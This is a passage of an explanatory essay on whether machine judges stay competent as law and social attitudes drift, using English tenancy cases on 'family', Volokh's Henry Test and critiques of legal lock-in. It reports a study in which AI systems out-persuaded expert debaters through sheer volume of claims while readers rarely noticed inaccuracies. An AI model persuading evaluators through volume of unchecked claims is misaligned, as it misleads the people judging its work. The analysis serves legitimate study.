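# Whether machine judges stay competent as law and society change

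## What a machine judge is tested on, and what can change afterwards

A machine judge is a computer system that decides legal disputes, or whose proposed decision a human official normally adopts. The systems that courts use today recommend a decision and leave a human to sign it. Before a court uses such a system, somebody has to test and approve it, which is called certification. The test compares the system's decisions with some measure of a correct decision, and both the measure and the test cases come from a particular time. The system may then stay in use for years while parliaments amend statutes, higher courts depart from their earlier rulings and people change their minds about what is reasonable or decent. Drift is any such change in the world that makes the system's decisions less correct than they were when it was tested.

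Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much drift matters. Some think repeating the test at intervals is enough. Others fear that the law would stop developing once machines applied it, and a few consider a judge that never changes an advantage. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what such a test could measure.

### What the system has learned, and up to when

Recent proposals for machine judges mostly involve large language models, the technology behind chatbots. To build one, a developer collects an enormous amount of text and trains the model to predict the next word in a passage (strictly, the next fragment of a word). After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the words that actually came next a little more probable. The parameters end up encoding grammar, facts and a good deal of law, because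 the text contained them. The developer then trains the model further to favor answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, and freezes the parameters until the next version.

The text used to train a model ends at a date called the training cut-off. Most of the text is much older than that, so the model reproduces a blend of usage from many years, with little from the most recent ones.

Retrieval solves part of this problem. Software searches a database of current documents for passages that look relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then use last week's judgment without being retrained. This works very well for an amended section of an Act, but less well for a change in what people regard as reasonable, because there may be no document to find and because the model still processes the retrieved passages with parameters fixed at the cut-off.

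### Three routes to showing accuracy

*Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, by the law professor Michael Hasday (2025), sets out three ways a machine judge might prove more accurate than a human one: consensus, comparison and process. Each gives a result tied to a particular date, though drift is not his subject.

Consensus means that everyone concerned accepts that the machine is better. Hasday finds no example in any court but does find one in baseball. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it crossed an imaginary box over home plate and a ball if it didn't. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even opponents of the automated system concede that it does better.

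To explain why baseball got there and courts have not, Hasday separates determinate cases, on which every judge who reviewed all the evidence would agree, from cases in which disagreement about the rule or the facts would persist. Take 100 cases. Let A be the number of determinate ones and B the number of the rest, and let C and D be the shares of determinate cases that humans and machines get wrong. A consensus can form if

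A × (C − D) > B.

With 95 determinate pitches, a human error rate of 8% and a machine error rate of zero, the left side is 7.6 and the right side is 5, so the condition holds. The condition is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the machine does worse than the human on every disputed case. Courts rarely meet it because people seldom litigate clear cases, though Hasday thinks asylum claims, foreclosures and patent applications may come closer.

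The consensus in baseball was about a particular strike zone, which has since changed. During minor-league trials, officials lowered the top of the automated zone after players complained that it was taller than they expected (Michigan Public, 2025). They also replaced the three-dimensional zone with a flat one, which contradicts the written rule but matches what players and fans consider a strike. In 2026 the major leagues began letting teams appeal an umpire's calls to the machine, which overturned 54% of the challenged calls in that first season, according to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026). Teams choose which calls to challenge, so that figure is not a good measure of umpires' overall accuracy.

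*Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from the umpire-grading site UmpScorecards, treats the new strike zone as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". The site's old method allowed umpires a margin of error, and dropping that margin counts about 1.5 more pitches in every hundred as mistakes. Regrading past umpires on the new zone lowers their accuracy by roughly another half a percent. The site left its records from before 2026 on the old scale and accepts that this makes comparisons over time difficult. So even in baseball, where nobody disputes that the machine is better, an accuracy score means little unless readers know which year's definition of a strike it uses.

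In cases without a consensus, the test is to compare the machine with human judges. This requires an agreed legal objective, a measure of how well a judge achieves it, and evidence that the machine scores higher. Bail is the usual example. The agreed aim is to prevent flight and danger while jailing as few people as possible, and the usual measure is how many released defendants miss court or are arrested again. Hasday cites a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm could have cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing defendants at the same rate as the judges. Critics reply that a defendant may miss a hearing because of a sick child rather than flight, and that arrests depend on policing as well as crime. If police practice changes, the same defendant has a different chance of being arrested again, so scores from before the change no longer apply.

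Few areas of law have outcomes that can be counted, so Hasday proposes measuring how often higher judges agree with the machine, which would work in more areas. He prefers this to Eugene Volokh's Henry Test, in which expert evaluators ask whose legal work persuades them. The higher court's ruling serves as the reference judgment, an independent decision of the same case that the machine is scored against. His example is the US immigration system, where 23 appeal judges review written records and a federal court must hear any further appeal within its jurisdiction. Machines could take some of the 23 seats, and the federal court's rulings would show whether they or their human colleagues did better.

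Sometimes a lower court correctly follows a precedent that the higher court then overrules in that very case. Hasday would leave such cases out of the comparison, as they are few and easy to identify. Excluding them is fair to the lower court, which had no authority to depart from the precedent. But the score then omits the occasions on which the higher court openly changes the law, so a high score shows that the machine applied the law as it stood.

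The process route relies on how the machine reaches its answer rather than on an external check of that answer. The machine predicts how each qualified human judge would rule and adopts the majority view. The justification is the Condorcet Jury Theorem, under which a majority of judges is right more often than any one of them if each is more likely than not to be right and they decide independently. With judges who are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%. Hasday also requires that the question have two possible answers, that the judges count as equally qualified, and that each be equally likely to get the case.

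Even then, "the majority" can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose judges A and B each have a two-in-three chance of granting a motion and judge C is certain to deny it. If each judge counts as one vote for their more likely ruling, the majority favours granting by two to one. But a litigant assigned one of the three at random has a 5/9 chance of denial. Hasday leans towards the second calculation in theory, but worries that it gives the most predictable judges too much weight.

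Whichever calculation the designers choose, the machine reproduces the decisions of judges who were on the bench when the designers collected the data. Hasday sees this problem in the US federal sentencing guidelines, whose drafters relied largely on an analysis of 10,000 actual cases. He writes that the guidelines "froze" typical practice when they were created, with no assurance that they would match the median judge later. Updating them every year would help only partly, because judges start from the guideline range and nobody can observe what sentences they would have given without it.

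### Separating the cases from the right answers

After a machine judge is certified, a legislature may amend the statute, or a higher court may overrule or narrow a precedent. Social facts change, such as how many couples live together unmarried, and so do the attitudes that legal standards refer to. A standard is a test such as "reasonable", which a judge has to interpret using current facts and attitudes, whereas a rule such as a speed limit has a fixed trigger. The mix of cases reaching the court can also change while the law stays the same.

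Statistics has a notation for sorting these changes, in which x is everything the system receives about a case and y is the right answer. p(x) describes how often each kind of case arrives, and p(y|x), "the probability of y given x", describes which answer is right for that kind of case. Their product, p(x, y), describes the whole caseload with its correct outcomes.

Input shift is a change in p(x), the mix of cases that arrive, while p(y|x) stays the same, so each kind of case still requires the same decision as before. Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), which means the same facts now require a different decision. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest change to adapt to, because p(y|x) is what a model of this type is trained to learn.

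The terms vary between authors. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, uses "concept drift" in the narrow sense just given, whether or not p(x) also changes. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses it for any change in p(x, y), which would include input shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls input shift "pure covariate drift".

A hypothetical example shows how the two interact. Suppose a machine decides who may take over a dead tenant's home. It is right in 98% of claims by widows and 70% of claims by unmarried partners, and partners bring 5% of the claims, so overall it is right 96.6% of the time. If input shift raises the partners' share to 30%, accuracy falls to 89.6%, although the law has not changed and the machine handles each kind of claim as well as before. Suppose instead that the mix stays the same but the right answer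 for partners reverses. The machine is then right in only 30% of their claims, yet its overall accuracy is still 94.6% because those claims are rare. A complete reversal of the law for a small group can therefore have little effect on the overall score. If both changes happen together, accuracy falls to 77.6%.

Whether an amended statute counts as concept drift depends on whether the machine retrieves current law. If it receives only the facts of a dispute, the amendment is concept drift, because the same facts now lead to a different outcome. If it also receives the current statute, the amendment is part of the input x, so the machine faces an unfamiliar input rather than a changed answer. Even with retrieval, a change is still concept drift if nobody has yet written it into a document the system can find.

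### The word "family" in English tenancy law

English rent control is a good example of a law whose crucial word stayed the same while its application changed. From 1920, the Rent Acts allowed a tenant's widow to take over the tenancy or, if there was no widow, a member of the tenant's "family" who had been living there. "Widow" works as a rule, but "family" became a standard in 1949, when the Court of Appeal told judges to ask whether an ordinary man would have called the person a member of the tenant's family.

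In *Gammans v Ekins* (1950), Mr Ekins had lived with the tenant, Mrs Smith, for about twenty years and had taken her name, but they had not married and had no children. The county court judge counted him as family. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and Lord Justice Asquith thought it "an abuse of the English language" to call such a couple family. Three years later the same court accepted as family an unmarried woman who had two children with the tenant.

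Olive Fox had no children. She lived with Jack Wright as his wife for decades until he died in 1961, then stayed on in their house under his name. In 1973 a new landlord found out that she was not Wright's widow. The county court judge held in November 1974 that he had to follow Gammans. He expressed regret and gave Fox, who was 74, twenty-eight days to leave. In *Dyson Holdings Ltd v Fox*, decided in October 1975 and reported in 1976, the Court of Appeal let her stay.

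The three appeal judges in *Dyson Holdings Ltd v Fox*, reported in Estates Gazette, agreed on the result but gave different accounts of what had happened to the law. Lord Denning thought the court was free to abandon a decision that no longer fitted modern thinking. For anyone who doubted this, he added the more conventional ground that the earlier decision in Gammans had been wrong from the start, because the meaning of an ordinary word was for the trial judge to settle. Lord Justice James held that Gammans was right and still binding, but only on what "family" meant when it was decided. Lord Justice Bridge likewise thought that a ruling on an ordinary word should not bind once the word's meaning had changed.

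The difference matters for certification. On James's account, a machine that matched Gammans in 1950 would have passed a sound test and later become wrong through concept drift. If Denning's conventional ground is right, there was no drift, and the examiners would have marked the machine against a wrong answer.

Bridge gave two reasons for thinking that the ordinary man of 1975 would say yes. Unmarried unions had become far more common, which on its own would only bring more such claims to court, a change in p(x). The stigma had also almost gone, which affects p(y|x). It probably faded partly because such couples became common.

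The answer also did not change on any particular day. James would not have been satisfied that attitudes had changed by 1955, but was confident that they had by 1970. The legally relevant date, Mr Wright's death in 1961, fell in between, and James thought it would be "harsh and somewhat ossified" to decide against Miss Fox for that reason. Engineers simulate similar gradual change when they test software. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes gradual concept drift as a mixture in which each case keeps its old label with probability 1 − α and takes a new one with probability α, where α varies over time. The simulation's designers know α because they set it, but nobody knew it in 1961, and the courts did not provide a reference judgment for that year until fourteen years later.

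A machine certified in 1950 would almost certainly have ordered Miss Fox out, but so did the human judge in 1974, and for a respectable reason. Hasday's scoring would count both decisions as errors, because it excludes only explicit overrulings and only Denning said that Gammans was wrong. The other two judges limited Gammans to its time. So at the level of the county court, the old machine would have done no worse than the human.

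The trouble would have come if a machine had replaced the appeal judges. Retrieval would have supplied the 1920 wording and Gammans, both of which supported the wrong result. It might also have found the newer statutes and decisions on family property that James took as signs of changing views. None of these decided the point, and we can only guess whether a model trained on text from before 1950 would have drawn his conclusion from them.

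The courts took a while to settle on the new answer. In 1979, the House of Lords, then the highest court, declined to say how far changed attitudes had widened the meaning of "family" (*Carega Properties SA (Formerly Joran Developments Ltd) v Sharratt*, reported in Estates Gazette). A year later, Estates Gazette reported, the Court of Appeal split over whether the word covered a man who had lived with the tenant for nearly twenty years while still married to someone else. An examiner who wanted to recertify a machine in those years would have had trouble deciding which answers to mark correct.

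Martin Fitzpatrick's claim reached the House of Lords in 1999. He had lived with his partner, Mr Thompson, from 1976 until Thompson's death in 1994, and had nursed him for the last eight years. Parliament had by then left the word "family" unchanged, but a 1988 amendment had extended "spouse" to anyone living with the tenant "as his or her wife or husband", so a couple like Miss Fox and Mr Wright no longer needed the family clause. Mr Fitzpatrick argued that he was a spouse or, if not, a member of the family. Estates Gazette's *Fitzpatrick v Sterling Housing Association Ltd* records that he lost on the first point and won on the second. The vote was three to two, with Lord Hutton and Lord Hobhouse dissenting, according to The Independent's *Law Report*.

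Lord Slynn, whose opinion the case digest *Same Sex Partner to Inherit as Family Member* quotes, thought the court should ask what characteristics made a family under the 1920 Act and whether two men could have them today. He thought it irrelevant that people in 1920 would have said two men could not be a family. On that approach, the test had stayed the same since 1920 and only its application had changed. A machine that had learned the characteristics, rather than a list of who had won and lost, might in principle have kept up with that change. But the training material that past cases offered was the list, including Gammans.

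The case also shows that Hasday's routes can lead to different rulings. Counting the county court and the Court of Appeal, five of the nine judges who heard Mr Fitzpatrick's claim ruled against him. This is not quite the vote Hasday has in mind, because his process route polls judges of equal rank. But a machine built to follow the majority of those nine would have ruled against Mr Fitzpatrick, while one scored on agreement with the highest court would have needed to let him stay.

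His argument failed in 1999, but in 2004 the House of Lords reconsidered the spouse clause in another case, Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza, and a same-sex partner succeeded under it. The clause's wording had not changed, but the Human Rights Act 1998 had since come into force, and it requires courts to read other legislation compatibly with human rights where they can. A search for amendments to the clause would not have revealed this change in the law.

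## The view that regular re-examination is enough

The obvious remedy for an outdated machine judge is to test it again and replace it if a better one is available. The law professor Eugene Volokh proposes this in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), an essay that mostly argues that courts should accept machine judges once they can write persuasive opinions. He discusses social change for only a couple of pages near the end, but his answer to it follows from how he wants machines tested.

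### How the Henry Test works

The test takes its name from John Henry, the railroad worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill, won, and died of the effort. Volokh thinks the race set the wrong standard, because the railroad could never have hired a team of John Henrys. He argues that a machine only has to match the average person it would replace. That means the average trial judge for a trial court, and the average serious candidate, usually an experienced appeal judge, for the US Supreme Court.

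The testers give the same tasks to the program and to a group of human professionals. Volokh suggests ten people and ten tasks. If the job is writing briefs (the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court), ten lawyers write ten briefs each and the program writes on the same issues. If the job is judging, judges and the program write opinions explaining how they would decide. A panel of evaluators, perhaps ten retired judges, reads the work without knowing which is the program's, and each evaluator reports what persuaded them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. The panel need not be unanimous, and a cautious court system could require more than a bare majority.

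The organizers test fact-finding separately. To test whether a machine can tell that a witness is lying, they need cases in which they already know the truth, and they count how often each contestant finds it. Persuasion is the measure for questions of law and for applying the law to known facts, such as deciding who counts as "family".

Volokh would score a judge on persuasion, even though litigants want the right answer, because lawyers disagree about what that answer is. A single lawyer may also think several answers defensible, especially under a standard such as reasonableness. A test of correctness would have to settle those disagreements first, but an evaluator can always say whether an opinion led them to agree with its result. Volokh means actual agreement, not admiration for a clever argument for the other side. An evaluator who agrees believes that the machine got the law right,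 so has no obvious ground for calling it a bad judge. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said that if the machine did better than the humans, it would be hard to justify preferring judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

The panel's agreement is therefore the reference judgment. Unlike Hasday's method, which cannot be used until a higher court rules, a panel can respond to a change in attitudes before any court has recognized it.

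Volokh would have the machine decide cases in a similar way. For each possible result, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can and estimates how persuasive that opinion is. It then adopts a result whose opinion it rates most persuasive. Persuasiveness always depends on the audience. If the machine learned to estimate it from readers in one decade, its estimates may be wrong for readers in the next, even if the statutes are the same.

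Courts would first use the program to draft opinions for human judges, who would check each one. If the judges rarely had to change a draft, and the program passed the Henry Test, courts would let it decide cases itself. Volokh compares this to a law firm promoting an associate to partner. The firm stops reviewing each piece of work and relies on one overall assessment, which he describes as a switch from "retail" to "wholesale" evaluation. After the switch, nobody routinely checks individual decisions, so the age of the assessment matters a great deal.

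### A new test every three years

US federal judges serve for life so that their rulings aren't affected by fear of losing their job or hope of a better one. Volokh sees little need for life tenure with a machine, which has no career to protect. He also expects the technology to keep improving. So he suggests replacing machine judges about every three years, roughly as often as people upgrade their computers, and rerunning the Henry Test on the versions then available.

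The legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman worried that machine judges might stay "fundamentally unchanging" through events that would move a human judge. In response, Volokh accepts that machines may be worse than people at absorbing social change, but argues that a machine does not have to react to those events as long as the evaluators who choose its successor do.

A supreme court whose philosophy could change completely every three years would be a poor check on public panics about terrorism or street crime. Volokh would therefore let the machines change but keep the panel that evaluates them stable, with evaluators serving staggered eighteen-year terms. He borrows that length from proposals to limit the terms of Supreme Court justices, but says a country could choose any length, depending on how it wants to balance stability against responsiveness.

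With those numbers, about a sixth of the panel would be new at each test. If sitting evaluators never changed their minds, a view that only newcomers held would take nine years to reach half the panel. That is slow, but Volokh wants some delay, and he thinks human judges may be slower. He notes that critics already complain that courts care too much about stability and precedent, and that the most influential judges tend to keep the values they were raised and educated with decades earlier. A machine chosen by evaluators more in touch with current attitudes might keep up better.

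### Do human judges keep their old views?

The evidence on this is mixed. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, estimated the political position of every US Supreme Court justice in each term from 1937 to 2005. (The "drift" in their title is movement in a judge's own views, not a change in the world.)

The mix of cases changes from year to year, and this input shift can make a justice appear to change when she hasn't if researchers only count liberal and conservative votes. Suppose a justice allows police searches with a warrant and forbids searches without one. She will look liberal in a year when nine of ten cases involve warrantless searches, and conservative in a year when nine of ten involve warrants. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that uses the pattern of votes to estimate both where each justice stands on a left–right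 scale and where on that scale each case divides the court. Overlapping periods of service allow the model to compare justices who never sat together.

Of the 26 justices who served at least ten terms, 22 moved ideologically. Twelve went left, seven went right and three followed more complicated paths. Harry Blackmun, a famous example, dissented in 1972 when the court struck down the existing death penalty laws, but wrote in 1994 that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". He once told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before. Such shifts can decide cases. Epstein and colleagues calculate that Sandra Day O'Connor would probably not have cast the fifth vote for a law school's affirmative action program in 2003 if she had kept her early preferences.

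So Volokh's picture of judges preserving the values of their youth does not fit most long-serving justices. But that doesn't mean they kept up with society. The model treats an equal shift by all the justices as a change in the cases, not in the court. If all nine had gradually come to accept unmarried couples, as the public did, their scores would not have moved. The scores show only how justices moved relative to each other. David Souter moved left while Antonin Scalia, on the same court, moved right, and they cannot both have kept pace with public opinion.

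Some influences on judges have little to do with the public. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) compared the same judges before and after an intensive economics course that almost half of US federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. They found that after the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often and gave more or longer prison sentences. Judges of all backgrounds wanted to attend, and the organizers admitted them first come, first served, which makes it less likely that the course simply attracted people whose views were already changing. Professional circles may also matter. According to *Actors in the Judicial Process*, justices connected with the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, typically move further right over time, while other Republican nominees tend to become more moderate.

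Less is known here about ordinary judges, although Kaheny, Haire and Benesh argue in *Change over Tenure* (2008) that federal appeals judges may also behave differently at different stages of their careers.

These findings apply to Volokh's evaluators too. Eighteen years is long enough for a retired judge's views to change, so the panel could take on new attitudes faster than its members are replaced. But those attitudes might come from a legal network or the teachers of a popular course rather than from the public. Staggered terms would not prevent this, and a court system that wanted the panel to reflect the public would have to choose its members carefully.

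### Errors between tests

A machine judge can start to go wrong the day after it passes a test. Suppose, for illustration, that changes in the world make another 3 in every 100 of its decisions wrong each year. If it is tested every three years and each time replaced by a machine that corrects all these errors, the increase in its error rate grows steadily from zero to 9 percentage points just before the next test, and averages 4.5 points. Yearly tests would reduce the average to 1.5 points and the peak to 3.

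Volokh answers most complaints about machine errors by pointing out that human judges make errors too. That is fair, but his pass mark may be too low. If judges' accuracy holds steady, a machine that only just equals the average judge on test day will be worse than the average judge for the next three years. It would need to start 4.5 points ahead to match the judge on average over that period, and 9 points ahead to stay ahead until the next test. If human judges also fell behind by one point a year, the required leads would be 3 and 6 points. A court that expects drift should therefore require a margin at certification, based on a measured rate of decline for the kind of case involved.

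The interval could also be shorter. Volokh based his figure of three years on the habits of computer users, not on how fast law changes, and his argument doesn't depend on it. The law doesn't change at a steady rate. A single ruling from the highest court can immediately make a whole class of decisions wrong, and it would be sensible to retest after such a ruling rather than wait for the next scheduled date. More tests cost more money, but the cost per case could be small because one program may decide a large share of a country's cases.

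Relying on one widely used program also makes errors more serious. Volokh makes this point about hacking and hidden faults, where a weakness in such a program does far more damage than a weakness in one judge, but it also applies to drift. Human judges fall behind at different times and on different subjects, so a litigant who loses before one may win before another, while copies of one program would all be out of date in the same way. Volokh wants several competing designs in use, mainly for security. This would also reduce the harm from drift if the designs had learned different things about social attitudes, though designs trained on much the same text might not have.

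### The cases that nobody sets

An examination can only reveal errors in the cases it contains. In the earlier example of the hypothetical tenancy machine, unmarried partners bring 5% of the claims. If the examiners draw ten claims at random, there is a 60% chance that none comes from an unmarried partner. With fifty claims, the chance is still 8%.

Evaluators don't have to draw cases at random. Volokh suggests including scenarios that they consider politically important alongside routine ones. He also discusses publishing the program, so that an advocacy group that suspected a bias could run its own cases without asking the government's permission. A tenants' organization, for example, could submit a hundred claims by unmarried partners and publish the results. This is a good answer when somebody already suspects a problem, but Volokh admits that publication would also let litigants run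 thousands of versions of their own case to find wording that happens to make the program rule for them.

The English tenancy cases show how much the choice of questions matters. A machine certified in 1950 and retested every three years would have had its seventh retest in 1971. According to Lord Justice James, attitudes to unmarried couples had changed by then. A panel that set a case like Miss Fox's that year might have preferred an opinion in her favor, four years before the Court of Appeal reached that result. But the examiners would have needed a reason to reopen a question that Gammans appeared to have settled, and they would have needed to be open to the new answer. Miss Fox's county court judge still felt bound by Gammans in late 1974, and a panel of retired judges might well have found an opinion based on the same reasoning persuasive.

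Volokh does suggest that an all-human council could review the most divisive moral questions after the machines had ruled. A dispute over one rented house would be unlikely to go to that council.

When appeal judges develop a rule, they also have to predict how people will react to it, whether it will do more harm than good, and which later cases will be awkward. This ability is harder to examine, and Volokh concedes that the Henry Test is of "limited use" here. It can show which predictions the evaluators believed, but evaluators are not very good at foresight, and a machine might win by making the same mistakes as they do. He still thinks the test is the best measure available, since we rely on the same poor foresight when we choose human judges.

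Regular re-examination could test a little more than persuasion. After three years, the next panel could compare some of the machine's predictions with what happened. This would work for short-term effects, such as a rise in the number of claims, but much less well for a rule's influence on social norms over a generation.

### When a persuasive opinion is wrong

Volokh anticipates the worry that a machine might improperly sway its examiners. He answers that retired judges have spent decades listening to trained persuaders and should be good at rejecting improper appeals. No machine could outargue skilled humans when he wrote this, but there is now good evidence that some can, at least in arguments with the general public.

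Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Debaters who came back after about eight hours of coaching, using a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

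The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

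This is awkward for a test that scores persuasion, but it falls short of showing that a Henry Test would fail. The participants were online survey takers, not lawyers, and they heard one side in a conversation of about 15 minutes. Evaluators would read competing opinions on the same case and have time to look up the authorities. Human contestants could write at whatever length they liked, so the AI's speed would matter much less. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller, though still present, among people who knew a good deal about the issue (5.4 points at the 75th percentile of knowledge) than among those who knew little (7.0 points at the 25th). But knowing about a policy is not the same as having decades of experience on the bench, so these figures are not enough to predict how a panel of retired judges would do.

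The organizers could still take simple precautions, such as limiting the length of opinions and having someone check every citation and factual claim before the panel reads them. They might also ask the evaluators to vote again later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a vote taken immediately after reading may reflect persuasion when it is strongest.

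These precautions would catch an invented precedent or a repealed statute, but they would be much less effective at catching an outdated view of what is reasonable, because every citation in such an opinion can be accurate. An opinion against Miss Fox in 1974 could have passed all these checks and still rested on an outdated idea of the family. Only an evaluator who had noticed that attitudes had changed would have found it unpersuasive. Volokh's scheme will therefore keep needing people who know the law well and are in touch with current attitudes, and he acknowledges there may be fewer of them once machines do most legal work.

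## The view that machine judges would stop the law from developing

Volokh leaves it to the evaluators to notice that attitudes have changed and to choose a machine that reflects the change. His critics think this misses part of a judge's job. Judges mostly apply existing law, but sometimes they have to change it, or at least change how it applies, as the Court of Appeal did when it let Miss Fox stay in her home. A machine that only reproduces past decisions can't do this, so drift would expose a gap in its competence that was already there when it passed its test.

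The argument needs four claims:

1. Courts have to change or extend the law to decide some cases correctly.
2. A machine judge would not recognize those cases, or would decide them badly.
3. A human judge working with the machine would not reliably put this right.
4. Legislatures, higher courts and the machine's owners would not make the missing changes in time.

If all four hold, the law would stop developing, or develop much more slowly, wherever machines decide cases. Some of the four are much easier to defend than others.

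### Cases in which the law has to change

Nearly all lawyers would agree that courts sometimes change the law, at least in common law countries such as England, the United States, Australia and India. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, point out that a common law judge who decides a case also makes a rule, because judges in later cases with similar facts have to follow the decision. (In civil law countries such as France and Germany, judges rely mainly on statutes, and earlier rulings carry some weight but aren't binding.) The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that the "felt necessities of the time" had shaped legal rules more than logic had. Norum (2023), in *Changing All the Time*, quotes him in arguing that lawyers have a duty to keep people involved in the common law's development.

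But most cases don't require the law to develop. If a customer signed a contract, received the goods and didn't pay, the court only has to apply settled law. A court may have to do more when the facts are of a kind that nobody making the earlier rules foresaw, when a standard such as "reasonable" or "cruel and unusual" no longer applies as it used to, or when a precedent now looks wrong. These cases can be hard to spot in advance. According to Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, a judge's conscience rarely matters but is decisive in a few cases, and a case that looks routine can turn out to be one of them. Miss Fox's case looked like a routine claim by a landlord to recover a house from an occupier who was not the tenant's widow.

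Whether a judge needs to be able to depart from precedent also depends on the court. Valvoda and colleagues note that consistency requires lower judges to apply the law that higher courts have laid down. So only the Court of Appeal needed to be able to depart from Gammans. A machine in the county court could still usefully have flagged the precedent as doubtful, much as the judge there did by expressing regret.

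A failure to develop the law would barely affect an overall accuracy score, like the reversal for unmarried partners in the earlier example, but the harm can spread further because a precedent also governs later cases. Suppose a court system decides 100,000 cases a year and 20 of them call for a change in the law. A machine that got all 20 wrong would lose only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. But if each ruling would have settled 300 later claims, 6,000 more people would eventually get the wrong result.

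### Equitable and codified justice

The fullest account of how machines might affect the law's development is Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). It distinguishes equitable justice, in which a judge uses discretion and moral judgment to fit the result to the case, from codified justice, which puts standardization ahead of discretion. Codified justice is older than AI. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, the paper's examples include the US federal sentencing guidelines and the tables officials use to decide disability benefits.

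Every legal system mixes the two kinds of justice. Re and Solow-Niederman expect machines to push the mix towards codified justice because they are cheap, fast and apparently impartial, and because the firms selling them will have good reason to advertise the failings of human judges. As people get used to machine decisions, they may also start to care more about uniformity and less about mercy. Re and Solow-Niederman call this change "value updating", and it would make machine judges more attractive still.

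They raise four concerns about this process. People may be unable to understand how the system reaches its decisions (incomprehensibility). Reliance on data may make the law rigid (datafication). Comparison with machines may destroy people's faith in human judges (disillusionment). People may also stop taking part in the legal system or caring about it (alienation).

Datafication bears most directly on legal change. The views of human judges change without anybody planning it. Judges grow older, follow the news and have experiences that no lawmaker foresaw, and when they retire, younger people with different views replace them. A program stays the same until somebody decides to change it. Re and Solow-Niederman give the example of the US Supreme Court, which seemed to change its views at once after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again after reports that American guards had abused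 prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They doubt that governments and programmers could agree on how to update a machine after such events, and they worry about what would be lost in turning the law into software.

The example also shows why some people would welcome the delay. A court that changes its mind within months of a terrorist attack may be adapting or panicking, and it is hard to tell which at the time. This is why Volokh wanted his panel of evaluators to change slowly.

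Datafication also means that machines rely on what the data record. A defendant's sincerity or remorse may leave little trace in a database, so a system built on that database tends to ignore it. Lawmakers might then adjust the law to suit the machine. Re and Solow-Niederman imagine a murder law that requires a "malignant heart". If machines can handle everything except that moral judgment, keeping a human to make it starts to look inefficient, and the legislature may remove the requirement. The law would still develop, but in whatever direction made it easier for machines to apply.

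These are predictions, and nobody has yet watched a legal system go through the whole process. They also fit some machines better than others. Any model with fixed parameters, including a language model, lacks unplanned updating. But the worry about remorse applies less to a language model, which can read a transcript or a letter of apology, than to a program that scores a few dozen recorded facts. Those who make these predictions also accept that a machine with built-in discretion and regular updates might respond to changing values better than human judges do.

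### Legal lock-in

Rebecca Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, explains why those updates might not happen. Legal lock-in is the added difficulty of changing a rule once it is built into software. The common law is already cautious, since courts follow precedent and a ruling gains strength as later rulings build on it. But it can still change in small steps. One judge stretches a rule slightly to cover new facts, the next stretches it a little further, and after twenty years the rule may be quite different.

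To update software, by contrast, people have to notice that it contains an outdated rule, agree on a replacement, fund the change and get it past officials, suppliers and interest groups who prefer the old version. Crootof thinks this could be as hard as amending a statute. She says the software will probably remain out of date unless the law requires frequent retraining and sets aside a budget for it.

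It can also be hard to see what needs changing, because programmers settle many legal questions without announcing it, whereas statutes are public and judges normally explain why they depart from precedent. Crootof describes an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues in which programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits in New York. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, and programs written to follow its intent issued 1.5. Results also varied widely among the programs written to follow the letter of the law, with a standard deviation of 453. Their programmers had made different choices about how much measurement error to allow for and whether a run of violations counted as one offense. If a city adopted one of these programs, those choices would in effect become the law until somebody looked at the code.

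Language models with retrieval make explicit rules easier to update than they were in the programs Crootof had in mind. But a model's standard of reasonableness is spread across a vast number of parameters, so there is no line of code to correct. Standards like this are the most likely to need gradual change, and they are also the hardest to find and edit inside the model.

### Why a human partner may not help

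Most courts that adopt such systems will keep a human judge who can reject the machine's proposal. Crootof doubts for several reasons that this solves the problem, even though the human continues to learn about the world.

The main problem with overrides is that they work much less well for correcting an outdated rule than for handling an unusual case. The designers want to reduce human discretion, so they expect judges to step in only when a case is unusual. But when society changes, the machine starts to give bad answers in ordinary cases. Suppose it recommends eviction for every unmarried partner. A judge who has approved forty of these recommendations will see nothing exceptional about the forty-first, and consistency seems to be a reason for approving it.

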